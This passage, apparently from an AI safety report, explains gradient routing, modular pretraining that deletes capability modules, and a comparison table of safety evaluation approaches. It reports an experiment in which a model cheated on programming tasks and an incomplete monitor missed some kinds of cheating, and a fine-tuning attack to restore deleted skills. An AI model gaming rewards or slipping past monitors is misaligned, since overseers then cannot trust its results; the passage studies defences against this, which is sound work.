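In a second approach, developers decide in advance which data may change which weights. One method, gradient routing, sets the gradient to zero for chosen parameters on chosen examples, so that a capability forms mainly in one part of the network, which developers can then delete. *Gradient Routing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment with children's stories in which text about trees could update only certain added dimensions. After the researchers deleted those dimensions, the model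 was nearly as bad at predicting text about trees as one that had never trained on such stories.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows the idea. Its output for a dangerous skill is u + v, both weights start at zero, and training on examples of the skill pushes the output to 10. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends with u = 5 and v = 5, so deleting v would leave half the skill. If the developers block the gradient for u on these examples, training ends with u = 0 and v = 10, and deleting v would remove the skill completely.

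In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied this to pretraining models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. By deleting different modules, they could get several versions of the model from one training run, each of which behaved much like a model trained without text on the deleted subjects.

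Roland and colleagues scored each version by the share of the ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss on a subject. A score of 1 means the version predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model. When only half of the data had subject labels, gradient routing lowered the average score on deleted subjects to 0.60. Filtering lowered it only to 0.85, because unlabelled text about those subjects stayed in the training data. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised, similar unlabelled text mostly updates that module too, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

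The deleted capabilities were also harder to restore by fine-tuning than capabilities suppressed after pretraining. But the researchers allowed only about 500,000 tokens for this attack, and they measured loss on text instead of performance on dangerous tasks. They do not know how later instruction training or RLHF would affect the separation. If a dangerous capability depends on the same knowledge as a useful one, it may be impossible to delete the dangerous one without damaging the useful one.

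Ward and colleagues used routing in reinforcement learning to deal with their incomplete monitor. They froze the original model and added two sets of neurons. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the second set, and all other answers updated both. They also trained the first set alone on programming problems where the model could not cheat. After training, they deleted the second set. Cheating of all kinds fell nearly to zero. In a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they left out the routing but still deleted the second set, the model cheated in about 22 per cent of its answers.

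The routed model hardly learned the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. This may be because the monitor did not affect the reward, so switching to cheating that the monitor could not detect would not have increased it. Routing can therefore work with an incomplete list of behaviours. Developers still have to recognise some examples of the problem during training and test the model after the deletion.

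### What each approach can establish

| Approach | What developers measure or change | What a good result supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Share of neurons that tests activate | The tests used most of the network | A few inputs can reach nearly 100 per cent while errors remain |
| Inputs | Rate of acceptable conduct on sampled uses | A limit on the failure rate for similar uses | Real use differs from the sample, or failures are too rare to appear |
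| Rare-failure estimates | Small probabilities of harm on each input | A forecast for many more inputs of the same kind | New kinds of input, and errors in the forecast |
| Behaviours | Share of grid cells below a stated unsafe rate | Limits for named capabilities in named contexts | The list is incomplete or too coarse |
| Representations | Features active in deployment, and conduct on inputs that activate them | Gaps in the safety data, and limits for known features | The known features are incomplete and vary between autoencoders |
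| Latent adversarial training | Conduct under disturbed activations | Resistance to the disturbances that the search found | The harmful activation lies outside the region or the search misses it |
| Gradient overlap | Predicted effect of safety examples on a target skill | A better choice of training examples | The prediction holds only for small steps |
| Gradient routing | Which examples may update which weights | Removal of a capability along with its weights | Useful and dangerous capabilities overlap, or too few examples have labels |

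A company with a mailbox assistant could combine several of these. Comparing features might reveal that its safety data lacks contact lists, which would suggest a new column for the grid. The company could use gradient overlap to help choose training examples for that column, then test the model on held-out requests to see whether the training had worked. To estimate how often the assistant will send a fraudulent email, the company would still have to sample requests like those its users make, and repeat the tests whenever it retrained the model or added a tool.
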